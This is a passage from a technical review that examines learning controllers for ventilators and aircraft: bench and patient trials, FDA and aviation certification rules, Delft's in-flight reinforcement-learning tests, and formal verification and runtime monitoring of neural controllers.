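The network is fixed, so unlike the Georgia Tech controller, it cannot learn a wrong correction from a cough. But a cough produces pressures unlike any in its training data, and the study did not test what correction the network would add to the PID command. Google's article lists spontaneous breathing and coughing as open problems. It describes ventilation through a mask as the most important problem, because the pressure in the mask is hard to distinguish from the pressure in the lungs.

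### From tracking error to a patient's lungs

A controller can follow its target perfectly and still harm a patient. If the baseline is 5 cmH2O, the waveform that peaks at 35 cmH2O delivers 0.3 litres to the stiffest test lung and 1.5 litres, about three times a normal breath, to the softest. The tracking error is zero in both cases, so a doctor still has to choose a waveform that suits the patient.

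A controller can also have a low average error and still be briefly dangerous. If an inhalation is measured 30 times, a controller whose pressure is 0.5 cmH2O too high at every measurement has the same average error as one that is exact at 27 measurements and 5 cmH2O too high at the other three. A safety test would need to report the highest pressure and the volume delivered as well as the average error.

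The improvement may also be small in medical terms. If a PID controller's average error is 1 cmH2O, a 22% reduction removes 0.22 cmH2O. At a compliance of 0.05 litres per cmH2O, that changes the volume by 11 millilitres, about 2% of a half-litre breath. Less overshoot could still matter for fragile lungs, and a controller that needs less retuning would save staff time, but neither benefit can be measured on a test lung.

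### Other controllers that track pressure

Some other designs learn while they run, though only in simulation. Hasan and colleagues use a neural network to retune a PID controller's gains continuously as conditions change. In their simulated ventilator, pressure reached its target faster than with an ordinary PID controller. As with adaptive controllers in aircraft, a stability margin calculated for fixed gains would not apply.

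Dilmen (2020), in *Robust PID Control of Multicompartment Lung Mechanics Model*, uses a neural network more indirectly, to estimate the disturbance acting on the lung during operation. The controller uses this estimate to work out quantities it cannot measure, and a PID controller then acts on the result. Dilmen chose a learning rate that guarantees the network's convergence, and in simulation the controller coped well even with large disturbances. The guarantee covers the network's learning, but not whether the patient's pressure stays safe while it learns. Dilmen proposes hardware-in-the-loop simulation as a step towards tests on patients.

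*Ventilator pressure prediction using recurrent neural network* (Diao and Wang, 2024) describes a simulator that predicts airway pressure during inhalation from the valve settings and the lung's properties. Diao and Wang present it as evidence that neural controllers track pressure better than the industry standard, but they measured prediction error, not how well a controller tracked pressure. A good simulator can help train a controller, but the controller would still need its own test.

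In the published work, the networks that learn during use have been tested only in simulation, and the one network that ran on physical test lungs does not learn during use.

### Systems that recommend settings

Other systems choose the targets that a pressure controller follows, such as peak pressure, breathing rate and the share of oxygen. These systems act over minutes or hours, and a doctor can usually check their advice.

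*Optimal Control of Mechanical Ventilators with Learned Respiratory Dynamics* (Ward, Asmar and colleagues, 2024) tested a ventilator control program on 100 simulated patients with acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe inflammation of the lungs. Every 30 minutes for 48 hours, the program chose six ventilator settings by simulating the next two hours under many possible treatments and picking the best. A detailed physiological simulator took 156 seconds to calculate one step, while a neural network trained to imitate it took about two seconds. With the network, the program could therefore compare 1,024 possible treatments, against 32 with the original simulator.

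The learned method roughly matched ARDSnet, a set of rules and tables that doctors already use. The simulated patients' blood acidity was in the healthy range 89% of the time under ARDSnet and 87% under the better of the two learned versions. The volume of each breath was in the healthy range 89% and 86% of the time, respectively. The program found a similar strategy without access to the rules, which is impressive. But the network had trained on simulations of the same 100 patients, with randomly chosen settings, so the result does not show how it would treat new patients.

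The benchmark also measured the most important danger poorly. Lung pressure at the end of inhalation stayed within its healthy range all the time under every method, including random settings and a deliberately aggressive strategy included as a bad example. It therefore could not be used to distinguish safe from harmful treatment. Ward and colleagues also found that their scoring formula and the health measures ranked the methods differently, and they list safety constraints and real patient data as future work.

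More recent systems, such as the one in *Advancing Safe Mechanical Ventilation Using Offline RL With Hybrid Actions* (2025), mostly use offline reinforcement learning, the method behind DeepThermal. *Ensuring Safety in Automated Mechanical Ventilation through Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds tests on digital twins, which are simulated copies of patients. In *Benchmarking Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for ICU Ventilator Settings* (2026), Chang and Kuo report that, in a simulated environment, some programs met the guidelines for removing a breathing tube better than doctors' recorded decisions did, especially for the sickest patients.

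### Test benches and animals

Engineers can test a controller on a hardware-in-the-loop bench after simulating it on a computer and before trying it on a patient. On the bench, a real ventilator ventilates a motorised lung that responds as a patient's would. In 2024, German researchers published a bench that imitates adults. Newborns are harder to imitate because a breath may be 10 millilitres or less, so the volume of gas left in the tubes and sensors is significant by comparison.

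*Model-in-the-Loop Simulation of Mechanical Ventilation in Neonates* (Pfannschmidt, Voigt and colleagues, 2025) took a first step towards such a bench. The system simulates the ventilator, tubes, sensors and patient, so it tests a control program but not the hardware. The team compared the model with recordings from two preterm lambs. Pressure, flow and volume matched very closely, though the team had given the model each lamb's measured compliance, which makes a match more likely. The simulated carbon dioxide signal had the right shape but the wrong size, because each animal produces and removes the gas at its own rate. This mismatch is a serious limitation for a controller meant to regulate carbon dioxide.

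*Closed-Loop Control of Arterial CO2 for Neonatal Mechanical Ventilation* (2024) reports that a controller performed adequately in preliminary experiments on live preterm lambs. The paper calls for further evaluation and a better estimate of carbon dioxide in the blood.

Models of patients who breathe for themselves are also improving. *Validation of a Computational Respiratory System Model for Mechanical Ventilation* (2026) describes a simulated patient, connected to an automatic ventilation controller, whose urge to breathe responds to carbon dioxide, oxygen and blood acidity. Engineers can add sedation or weak breathing muscles to the model, so they could test some situations missing from the Google and Princeton study before testing on animals.

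Nobody appears to have tested a neural pressure-tracking controller for a ventilator in animals or patients.

### Trials in patients

The best evidence on automatic ventilation comes from a commercial system that chooses settings using formulas and rules, not a learned pressure controller. *Effect of Automated Closed-Loop Ventilation vs Protocolized Conventional Ventilation on Ventilator-Free Days* (2026) reports the ACTiVE trial, which included 1,201 patients at seven intensive care units in the Netherlands and Switzerland. The system continually adjusted the ventilator according to oxygen, carbon dioxide and the patient's own breathing. The main outcome was ventilator-free days, the number of days in the first 28 that a patient was alive and off the ventilator.

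Patients had a median of 16.7 ventilator-free days with the automatic system and 16.3 with conventional care, a difference that could easily be chance, even though ventilation quality was higher with the automatic system. Ventilation quality measures how well the settings and readings stayed within good ranges.

The Bottom Line's *ACTiVE* (2026), an appraisal for intensive care doctors, points to possible reasons. The comparison group received unusually careful ventilation, and about a quarter of the patients had neurological problems and might have gained little from better lung settings. The researchers had enough data to assess ventilation quality in only 13% of patients. An automatic system might help more in a hospital with fewer specialists.

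The Bottom Line's further conclusion that the trial establishes the safety of automatic modes is a little too strong. Deaths within 28 days were 37.2% with the automatic system and 36.5% without it, a result compatible with a risk of death anywhere from 14% lower to 25% higher with the automatic system. Fewer patients in that group needed emergency measures such as being turned face down (14.4% against 20.3%), but this difference was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of outcomes tested.

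A smaller trial compared the same automatic system with conventional ventilation by giving each patient both, in three-hour periods. *Discrepancies between estimated and geometrically derived mechanical power in invasively ventilated patients* reports that the system reduced mechanical power, the energy the ventilator delivers per minute, in patients who made no effort to breathe. Mechanical power did not differ across the whole group, so results from fully sedated patients or passive test lungs may not apply to patients who make some effort to breathe.

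A program that recommends ventilator settings to doctors has produced a more encouraging result in children. The trade publication Respiratory Therapy reports a trial of 248 children with acute respiratory distress syndrome in which half the doctors used the program and the rest followed ordinary practice.

Weaning from the ventilator took a median of about 2 hours with the program and 25 hours without it. Doctors still controlled the settings, so the trial tested the program's advice, not automatic control.

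The evidence for learned systems so far comes from past records. VentPilot, which Lee and colleagues published in October 2026, recommends settings using offline reinforcement learning and doctors' preferences. *VentPilot’s ventilator-free days were an association*, an essay on the website Nonalgorithmic (2026), reports that patients whose actual care was closer to VentPilot's recommendations had 5.0 more ventilator-free days in a group of 283 and 3.1 more in a group of 1,011 at another hospital.

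Nobody had assigned these patients to follow VentPilot's advice. A patient who is recovering quickly may need only gentle settings, and if VentPilot also recommends them, agreement with it is partly a sign of an easier case. The researchers weighted the data to make the groups more alike, but weighting can correct only for recorded differences. The figures are also large. ACTiVE was designed to detect a gain of 1.5 days, which required about 1,200 patients and nearly five years. A randomised trial of VentPilot would need a similar number of patients to detect a similar effect.

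### What American regulators ask for

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has separate guidance for devices that respond automatically to a patient's body and for AI software that changes after approval, and both could apply to a learning ventilator.

FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) makes recommendations on design, laboratory testing, animal studies and labelling. It does not bind manufacturers, who may use another approach that satisfies the law. Many machines hold a physical quantity such as pressure at a set value. Lenz, in *Keeping the Patient in the Loop*, explains that devices raise a special concern when they instead control a measurement of the patient's body, because the patient becomes part of the control loop and staff may be less involved in responding to changes.

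That distinction puts a controller that only tracks airway pressure on the physical side, and one that adjusts breathing to regulate carbon dioxide on the physiological side. It is less clear for ventilators than for many devices, because the patient's lungs affect the pressure the controller regulates.

For software that changes, a manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with its original application. FDA (2024) recommends that the plan describe the intended changes, the methods for developing, validating and installing them, and their likely effects. The manufacturer can then make the covered changes without a new application for each one, according to *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (2025), a summary of the updated guidance by the law firm Ballard Spahr.

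This suits a retrained network well. For a pressure controller, the plan might allow retraining on data from a new type of valve, then require tests on all nine standard lung settings with six waveforms each. The manufacturer would install the new version only if, in all 54 tests, it stayed within a stated pressure limit and was at least as accurate as the old one.

Online learning is harder to fit into such a plan. If the weights change many times during a breath, the manufacturer has no time to validate each new version. It would have to show in advance that the learning rule and its limits are safe for every patient the device might treat, a problem the FAA's researchers could not fully solve for aircraft.

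Approval also doesn't prove that patients benefit. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, linked only 34 of those devices to registered prospective trials. The rules may change. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that AI guidance is among the FDA's priorities for fiscal year 2027.

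## Aircraft controllers that learn in flight, since 2022

Between November 2022 and December 2023, Delft University of Technology and the German Aerospace Center (DLR) flew a Cessna Citation II business jet, which Delft uses as a flying laboratory, with a controller that learned to steer the aircraft during each test without a built-in model of it. The controller used reinforcement learning but no neural network. Konatala, Milz and colleagues (2024) describe the flights as the first of their kind on an aircraft certified under CS-25, the European rules for large aeroplanes, in *Flight Testing Reinforcement Learning based Online Adaptive Flight Control Laws*.

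### A learned model and a quadratic cost

The controller learned two things. One was an incremental model, which predicts changes in the aircraft's motion over very short steps:

next change in motion = F × last change in motion + G × change in control

F describes how the aircraft's motion continues by itself, and G describes how strongly the aircraft responds to its control surfaces. Recursive least squares updated both estimates 1,000 times a second and gradually reduced the weight of old data. With the published setting for pitch, data lose half their weight in about 0.17 seconds. The model can follow a rapid change in the aircraft, but it is based on very little data at any moment. The vanes that measure the angle of attack have a delay of about 0.1 seconds.

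The controller also learned how costly each situation was likely to become. For pitch, the cost of one step was

Q × (pitch-rate error)² + R × (elevator angle)²

with Q at 50 and R at 1, so the controller cared mostly about tracking. It added up the expected costs of all future steps but multiplied them by a discount γ of 0.4 for each step ahead. A cost five steps away therefore counts for only 1%. The total was a quadratic function of the aircraft's state, with a matrix P of learned coefficients.

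With a single variable x, the pitch-rate error, this total is Px². If the elevator is at its neutral position and the motion is steady, the cheapest change in elevator angle is

Δu = −γPGx / (R + γPG²)

Suppose P is 50 and G is −0.1, so that lowering the elevator by 1 degree reduces the pitch rate by 0.1 degrees per second. If the nose is rising 1 degree per second too fast, the formula lowers the elevator by 1.67 degrees, which reduces the error to 0.83. If the estimate of G has the wrong sign, as it did in flight, the elevator moves 1.67 degrees the other way and the error grows to 1.17.

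Konatala and colleagues mention neural networks only as an alternative for cases where a quadratic cost is too simple, and warn that a network would need more computation and data. The flights are therefore evidence about online learning but not about neural networks.

### Preparing the controller for flight

A second paper by Konatala, Müller and colleagues, *Verification & Validation (V&V) of Reinforcement Learning based Online Adaptive Flight Control* (2024), lists 15 requirements and reports tests of 11. They did not test the controller's response to turbulence, its overshoot and settling, its tolerance of an engine failure, or its handling qualities.

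The controller had no model of the aircraft, but its designers used a detailed one to choose its settings. A search program looked for the combination of modelling errors that gave the worst tracking, and a second program retuned the controller for that case. The errors in aerodynamic properties went up to 10%, which is reasonable for an intact aircraft but far less than damage can cause.

In simulations at 85, 95 and 105 metres per second, the controller tracked worse at lower speeds. The team corrected this by varying Q with the pressure of the oncoming air. This is a form of gain scheduling, which designers of adaptive controllers often hope to avoid.

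The team automatically translated the design into C code and compared the code's behaviour with the original. It had also planned to run the flight software against a simulated aircraft, but could not connect the aircraft model to the software. Instead, it checked the real aircraft on the ground, including which way each control surface moved and whether the computer could finish its calculations in time. In the air, the team first ran only the model estimation and examined the results after landing. It then added the cost learning, and only then judged how well the controller flew.

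### The clutch and the safety pilot

The aircraft's autopilot hardware made it safe to fly such a program. As in 't Veld, Mulder and Looye (2018) explain in *Flight Tests on fault-tolerant autopilot control laws in laboratory aircraft Citation II*, the experimental computer moves the control surfaces through the autopilot's motors. A friction clutch between each motor and the control cables limits the force, so the pilot can overpower a wrong command or disconnect the system and fly by hand.

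Delft obtained approval for this equipment in 2012 without any control software, because the equipment was meant for testing unapproved software. The approval depended on showing that a pilot could recover from a hardover, in which a fault drives a motor to its extreme. One software fault could now cause hardovers in roll, pitch and yaw together, which the original autopilot's separate channels had prevented. In simulations, the worst case was a nose-down command with roll and yaw in the same direction. Flight tests then covered simultaneous hardovers in all three channels throughout the aircraft's range of speeds and altitudes.

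Like the F-15's limiter, this arrangement protects the aircraft from a bad command whatever its cause. But it relies on a pilot to react, and that pilot has an undamaged aircraft to fly. During the learning flights, engineers on board also watched a live comparison of predicted and measured motion so they could intervene if the model deteriorated.

### The trials and their failures

In each trial, the controller handled either pitch or roll and had to follow computer-generated commands. Afterwards, the team erased everything the controller had learned.

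The early trials used sequential learning. In the first successful one, the program moved the elevator up and down in a set pattern for 20 seconds to estimate the model, then fixed the model. It spent the next 40 seconds learning the cost, then fixed that too. The controller was no longer learning during the last 40 seconds, when the team judged the tracking. Trials of continuous learning began in August 2023. In these, after the first 20 to 25 seconds, the model, the cost and the commands changed together while the controller flew the aircraft.

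| Campaign | Trials | Unsuccessful | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | 8 | 4 | Wrong signs in the pitch model (2); oscillation or loss of level flight in roll (2) |
| August 2023 | 13 | 1 | Roll learning stopped too early |
| December 2023 | 15 | 2 | Flaps moved to 40 degrees and back while the controller was active |

The two pitch failures came from estimates of G with the wrong sign. The program had frozen these estimates before using them, so it could not correct them, and the elevator commands put the aircraft into an abnormal flight condition. Konatala and colleagues suspect that sensor noise and delay caused the errors. They suggest running the model more slowly or penalising estimates with a physically impossible sign. A simple runtime monitor could also have rejected the faulty estimates, because the direction of an elevator's effect on an intact aircraft is known.

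Sequential learning failed in all three roll trials. The Citation slowly rolls away from level flight if nobody corrects it, so it had drifted too far by the time the controller took over. Shortening the learning phases reduced the drift but left the program too little time to learn.

Five of the ten sequential trials failed, compared with two of the 26 that followed. Continuous learning probably explains much of the improvement, because the controller could now correct a wrong estimate during a trial, but the team had also gained experience and changed its test signals. The papers also define success loosely, giving no numerical limit for acceptable tracking and counting as successful some trials that the team described as oscillatory.

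### Landing gear, flaps and untested failures

To test adaptation, the pilots lowered the landing gear or extended the flaps before switching the controller on. The controller followed roll commands in each case, with some oscillation when the flaps were at 40 degrees. Because it started learning from scratch each time, these trials show that the method works on slightly different aircraft, but not that it can adjust when an aircraft changes.

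The December flights tested that directly in six trials. The controller passed the trial in which the pilots lowered and raised the landing gear, and all three in which they extended the flaps to 15 degrees and retracted them. It failed both trials in which they extended the flaps further, to 40 degrees. Konatala and colleagues count the adaptability requirement as met and do not explain the two failures, which involved the largest changes.

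Of the learned numbers, P differed most between the normal aircraft and the one with flaps at 40 degrees. This shows that the controller learned something different, but not that the difference helped. A trial with the flaps extended and the values from normal flight left unchanged would have tested that, but none of the 36 trials used that setup.

The flights included no simulated jammed surfaces or engine failures. The pilots did not steer through the learning controller, so the flights could not reveal the kind of pilot-induced oscillation that occurred on the F-15. Airspace limited the length of each trial, which could hide slow drift. The program added a small continuous wave to its commands to provide persistent excitation. An airline would need to know whether the estimates stay reliable without this wave, or whether passengers and machinery would tolerate it for hours.

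A neural controller may be tested in flight later. Neumark (2025), in the Delft thesis *Reinforcement Learning for Flight Control*, prepared one for a flight campaign by adding realistic sensor and actuator behaviour to the simulation. The network is trained before flight. It keeps a memory of recent measurements, which made it less sensitive to noise and delay than an ordinary network.

### The Citation X study

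*Nonlinear adaptive longitudinal controller and flight qualities validation for a business aircraft* (Andrianantara, Ghazi and Botez, 2026) presents a pitch controller for a larger business jet, the Cessna Citation X, with a neural network that learns online, but only in simulation. The design combines a fixed-gain PID controller, an incremental model estimated by recursive least squares, and the network, which corrects the model's errors. The network's learning rule includes the same restraining term as the Georgia Tech controllers of the 1990s.

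| | Citation II | Citation X |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Flight | Simulation |
| Neural network | None | One, learning online |
| Baseline controller in the loop | None | PID with fixed gains |
| Motion controlled | Pitch or roll | Pitch |
| Conditions | About 2,000 to 3,650 metres, 91 to 106 metres per second | 64 cruise conditions, from 1,500 to 12,200 metres |
| Changes to the aircraft | Landing gear and flaps | Elevator at half effectiveness; actuator noise |
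| Pilot steering through the controller | No | No |

The controller used the same tuning values in all 64 conditions. The pitch rate settled within 1.9 seconds, with a final error below 0.1% and an overshoot between 6% and 28%. Andrianantara and colleagues also simulated a 40-metre-per-second gust and moderate turbulence. Tracking improved when they added the model estimation to the PID controller, and again when they added the network. The network needed careful tuning because a high gain helped against disturbances but increased the error in calm air.

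Andrianantara and colleagues report Level 1 flying qualities at every condition, based on calculated quantities such as damping and frequency rather than pilots' ratings. The designers had chosen a reference model that met the Level 1 criteria, so a controller that followed it closely should meet them too. The researchers accept that a full assessment needs pilots in a simulator. The F-15 flights give a reason for caution, since one standard method predicted much worse ratings than the pilots gave.

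The paper calls the design certifiable and describes the criteria as FAA standards, although they come from a US military specification. Certification requires more than good flying qualities in simulation. All 64 conditions used the same weight and centre of gravity, which change as the aircraft burns fuel.

### What formal verification can prove about a fixed network

Formal verification uses mathematics to check every input in a chosen range instead of a sample. It has become practical for some fixed networks because many use units that output either zero or a weighted sum of their inputs. For any given combination of active units, the whole network reduces to a linear formula, and a tool can work through the possible combinations.

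In *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control*, Kessler, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2025) tried to verify a neural controller for a centimetre-scale drone design modelled on the gliding seed of the Javan cucumber. The drone steers by shifting its centre of mass and is meant to follow a straight, sloping path. The plant model has six state variables and describes flight in two dimensions without turbulence. The network has six inputs, hidden layers of six, four and one units, and one output, with only 77 adjustable parameters. It learned by imitating a PID controller in nine simulated flights.

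The team wanted to prove that, from any starting state, the drone would eventually come close to the path and stay close. No available tool could handle that statement, so they split it into two weaker ones.

The first concerned the network alone and required it to command the drone to pitch down whenever the drone is more than a certain distance above the path. The tool, Marabou, could prove this only for distances of at least 46 with ordinary training and 27 with the best alternative. It could prove the matching property below the path only for distances of at least 42, for every network. Kessler and colleagues call these regions too wide to be useful.

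The numbers may be even less informative than that. The permitted horizontal positions went up to 41.7 in the same units. If the greatest height was 4.3, as in a later test, no permitted input was more than 46 above the path, and the proof for the ordinary network succeeded only because there were no inputs to check.

The second statement included the drone's motion and required the drone to be within 2 units of the path after 20 seconds. A tool called CORA calculated a region certain to contain every possible flight from a range of starting heights. The proof succeeded for a network trained to resist small input errors and failed for the ordinary one. This failure does not show that the drone would miss the path, because the calculated region also contains flights that cannot happen.

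To get this result, the team had to simplify the full equations, which were too complex for CORA, and divide the starting heights into smaller ranges. They gave each of the other five variables a single starting value, because wider ranges made the calculated region grow until the program crashed. Some runs took more than eight hours. An aircraft controller would have to cope with three-dimensional motion, gusts and uncertain starting conditions.

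*Validation of Neural Network Controllers for Uncertain Systems Through Keep-Close Approach* (2022) compares the plant under neural control with a reference model known to behave well, and calculates in advance a worst-case bound on the difference between them. It uses bounds on how strongly the network and the uncertain parts of the plant can each respond to their inputs, and combines these with Lyapunov's method. The analysis can include time delays and unmodelled dynamics, which the stability proofs of the 1990s left out.

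*Validation of Neural Network Controllers for Uncertain Systems Through Keep-Close Approach* applies the method to a single-jointed robot arm and to guidance for an Apollo lander. The limit is guaranteed only for commands and uncertainties within the ranges the engineer specified, so damage that takes the plant outside them removes the guarantee, even if the network has not changed.

### Why learning invalidates the proof

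A proof, like a test result, applies only to the weights that engineers checked. For example, if a network has one unit that multiplies its input by 0.5, its output cannot exceed 1 for inputs from 0 to 2. If learning raises the weight to 0.6, an input of 2 gives 1.2, and the old proof no longer applies.

Engineers could instead prove the property for a range of weights, but the ranges compound from layer to layer. In the simplest case, with one unit per layer, letting every weight rise by 10% raises the largest output by 21% for two layers and by 46% for four. The proof then must cover combinations of weights that learning may never produce, and it is more likely to fail.

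Engineers can repeat the proof each time they retrain a network if the schedule allows hours of computing, but they can't repeat it after every change to a network that learns online, as the F-15's did.

### Checking a certificate during operation

Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, propose checking a certificate only for the situations that the system is about to reach. A certificate is a function whose properties prove that the system is safe. One kind, a barrier function B, must be zero or positive wherever the system may start and negative wherever it is unsafe. B must also satisfy a condition that stops the system from moving from where B is zero or positive to where it is negative.

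Suppose a quantity x must stay below 10. A possible barrier function is B = 10 − x, with the condition that x may rise no faster than 10 − x per second. At x = 5 it can rise by at most 5 per second, and at x = 9 by at most 1, so it has to slow down as it approaches the limit.

Proving that the condition holds everywhere requires much more computation as the number of variables grows. A grid with 100 points for each of six variables has a trillion points, but one flight follows a single path through that space. Henzinger and colleagues therefore use a runtime monitor that repeatedly calculates the region the system could soon reach and checks the certificate there. If the check fails, the monitor gives a warning and can start a fallback.

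The warning has to come early enough for the fallback to act. If the monitor observes the system every 0.1 seconds and the fallback needs one second, the monitor must check 1.2 seconds ahead and finish each check within 0.1 seconds. Henzinger and colleagues demonstrated the method on a satellite approaching another spacecraft and report that it needed little extra computing.

The monitor does not need access to the controller, which makes it attractive for controllers that learn in flight. The controller's weights could change freely as long as the predicted region covered every command the controller might give. But predicting that region requires a reliable model of the aircraft, and the model may no longer be accurate after new damage. A wider region would be safer but would cause more false alarms.

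### Where the aviation rules stand in 2026

Since the 2016 study for the FAA, regulators and standards bodies have concentrated on networks that stay fixed in use.

| Document | Learning during operation | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| FAA roadmap for AI safety assurance (2024) | Deferred | It treats systems that keep learning as a separate problem from those already trained |
| EASA guidance on machine learning (2024) | Excluded | It assumes that the model is frozen when EASA approves it |
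| EASA's proposed rules (November 2025) | Excluded | They build on the guidance and its assessment of a finished model |
| SAE and EUROCAE joint standard, ARP6983/ED-324 | Excluded from the first edition | Its process ends with a trained model that developers can verify and keep under control |

The FAA's roadmap is a plan and sets no requirements. It distinguishes "learned" AI, which is static in use, from "learning" AI, which continues to change, and favours introducing AI step by step. This approach could allow online learning later, but the roadmap gives developers no way to get it approved now.

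EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, also limits its guidance by how much authority the AI has. Konatala and colleagues point out that the guidance covers systems that assist people or work with them, but not more autonomous ones. A controller that moves the elevator many times a second without a pilot's approval would therefore be hard to bring under the guidance, even if its weights didn't change in flight.

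SAE and EUROCAE, the American and European bodies that write many aviation standards, designed their joint document to work alongside existing ones such as DO-178C. Developers who follow it need to show that the training data suit the intended use, that the trained model meets its requirements and that the installed software reproduces the model. With online learning, some of the training data do not exist until the aircraft is in service, and the installed model soon differs from the one the developers checked.

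Konatala and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the FAA had not certified any adaptive flight control system for use in American airspace, but the sources they cite for this claim are from 1992 and 2005. Under the current approach, a developer who wants to use flight data could retrain the network on the ground, freeze the new version and submit it as a design change.
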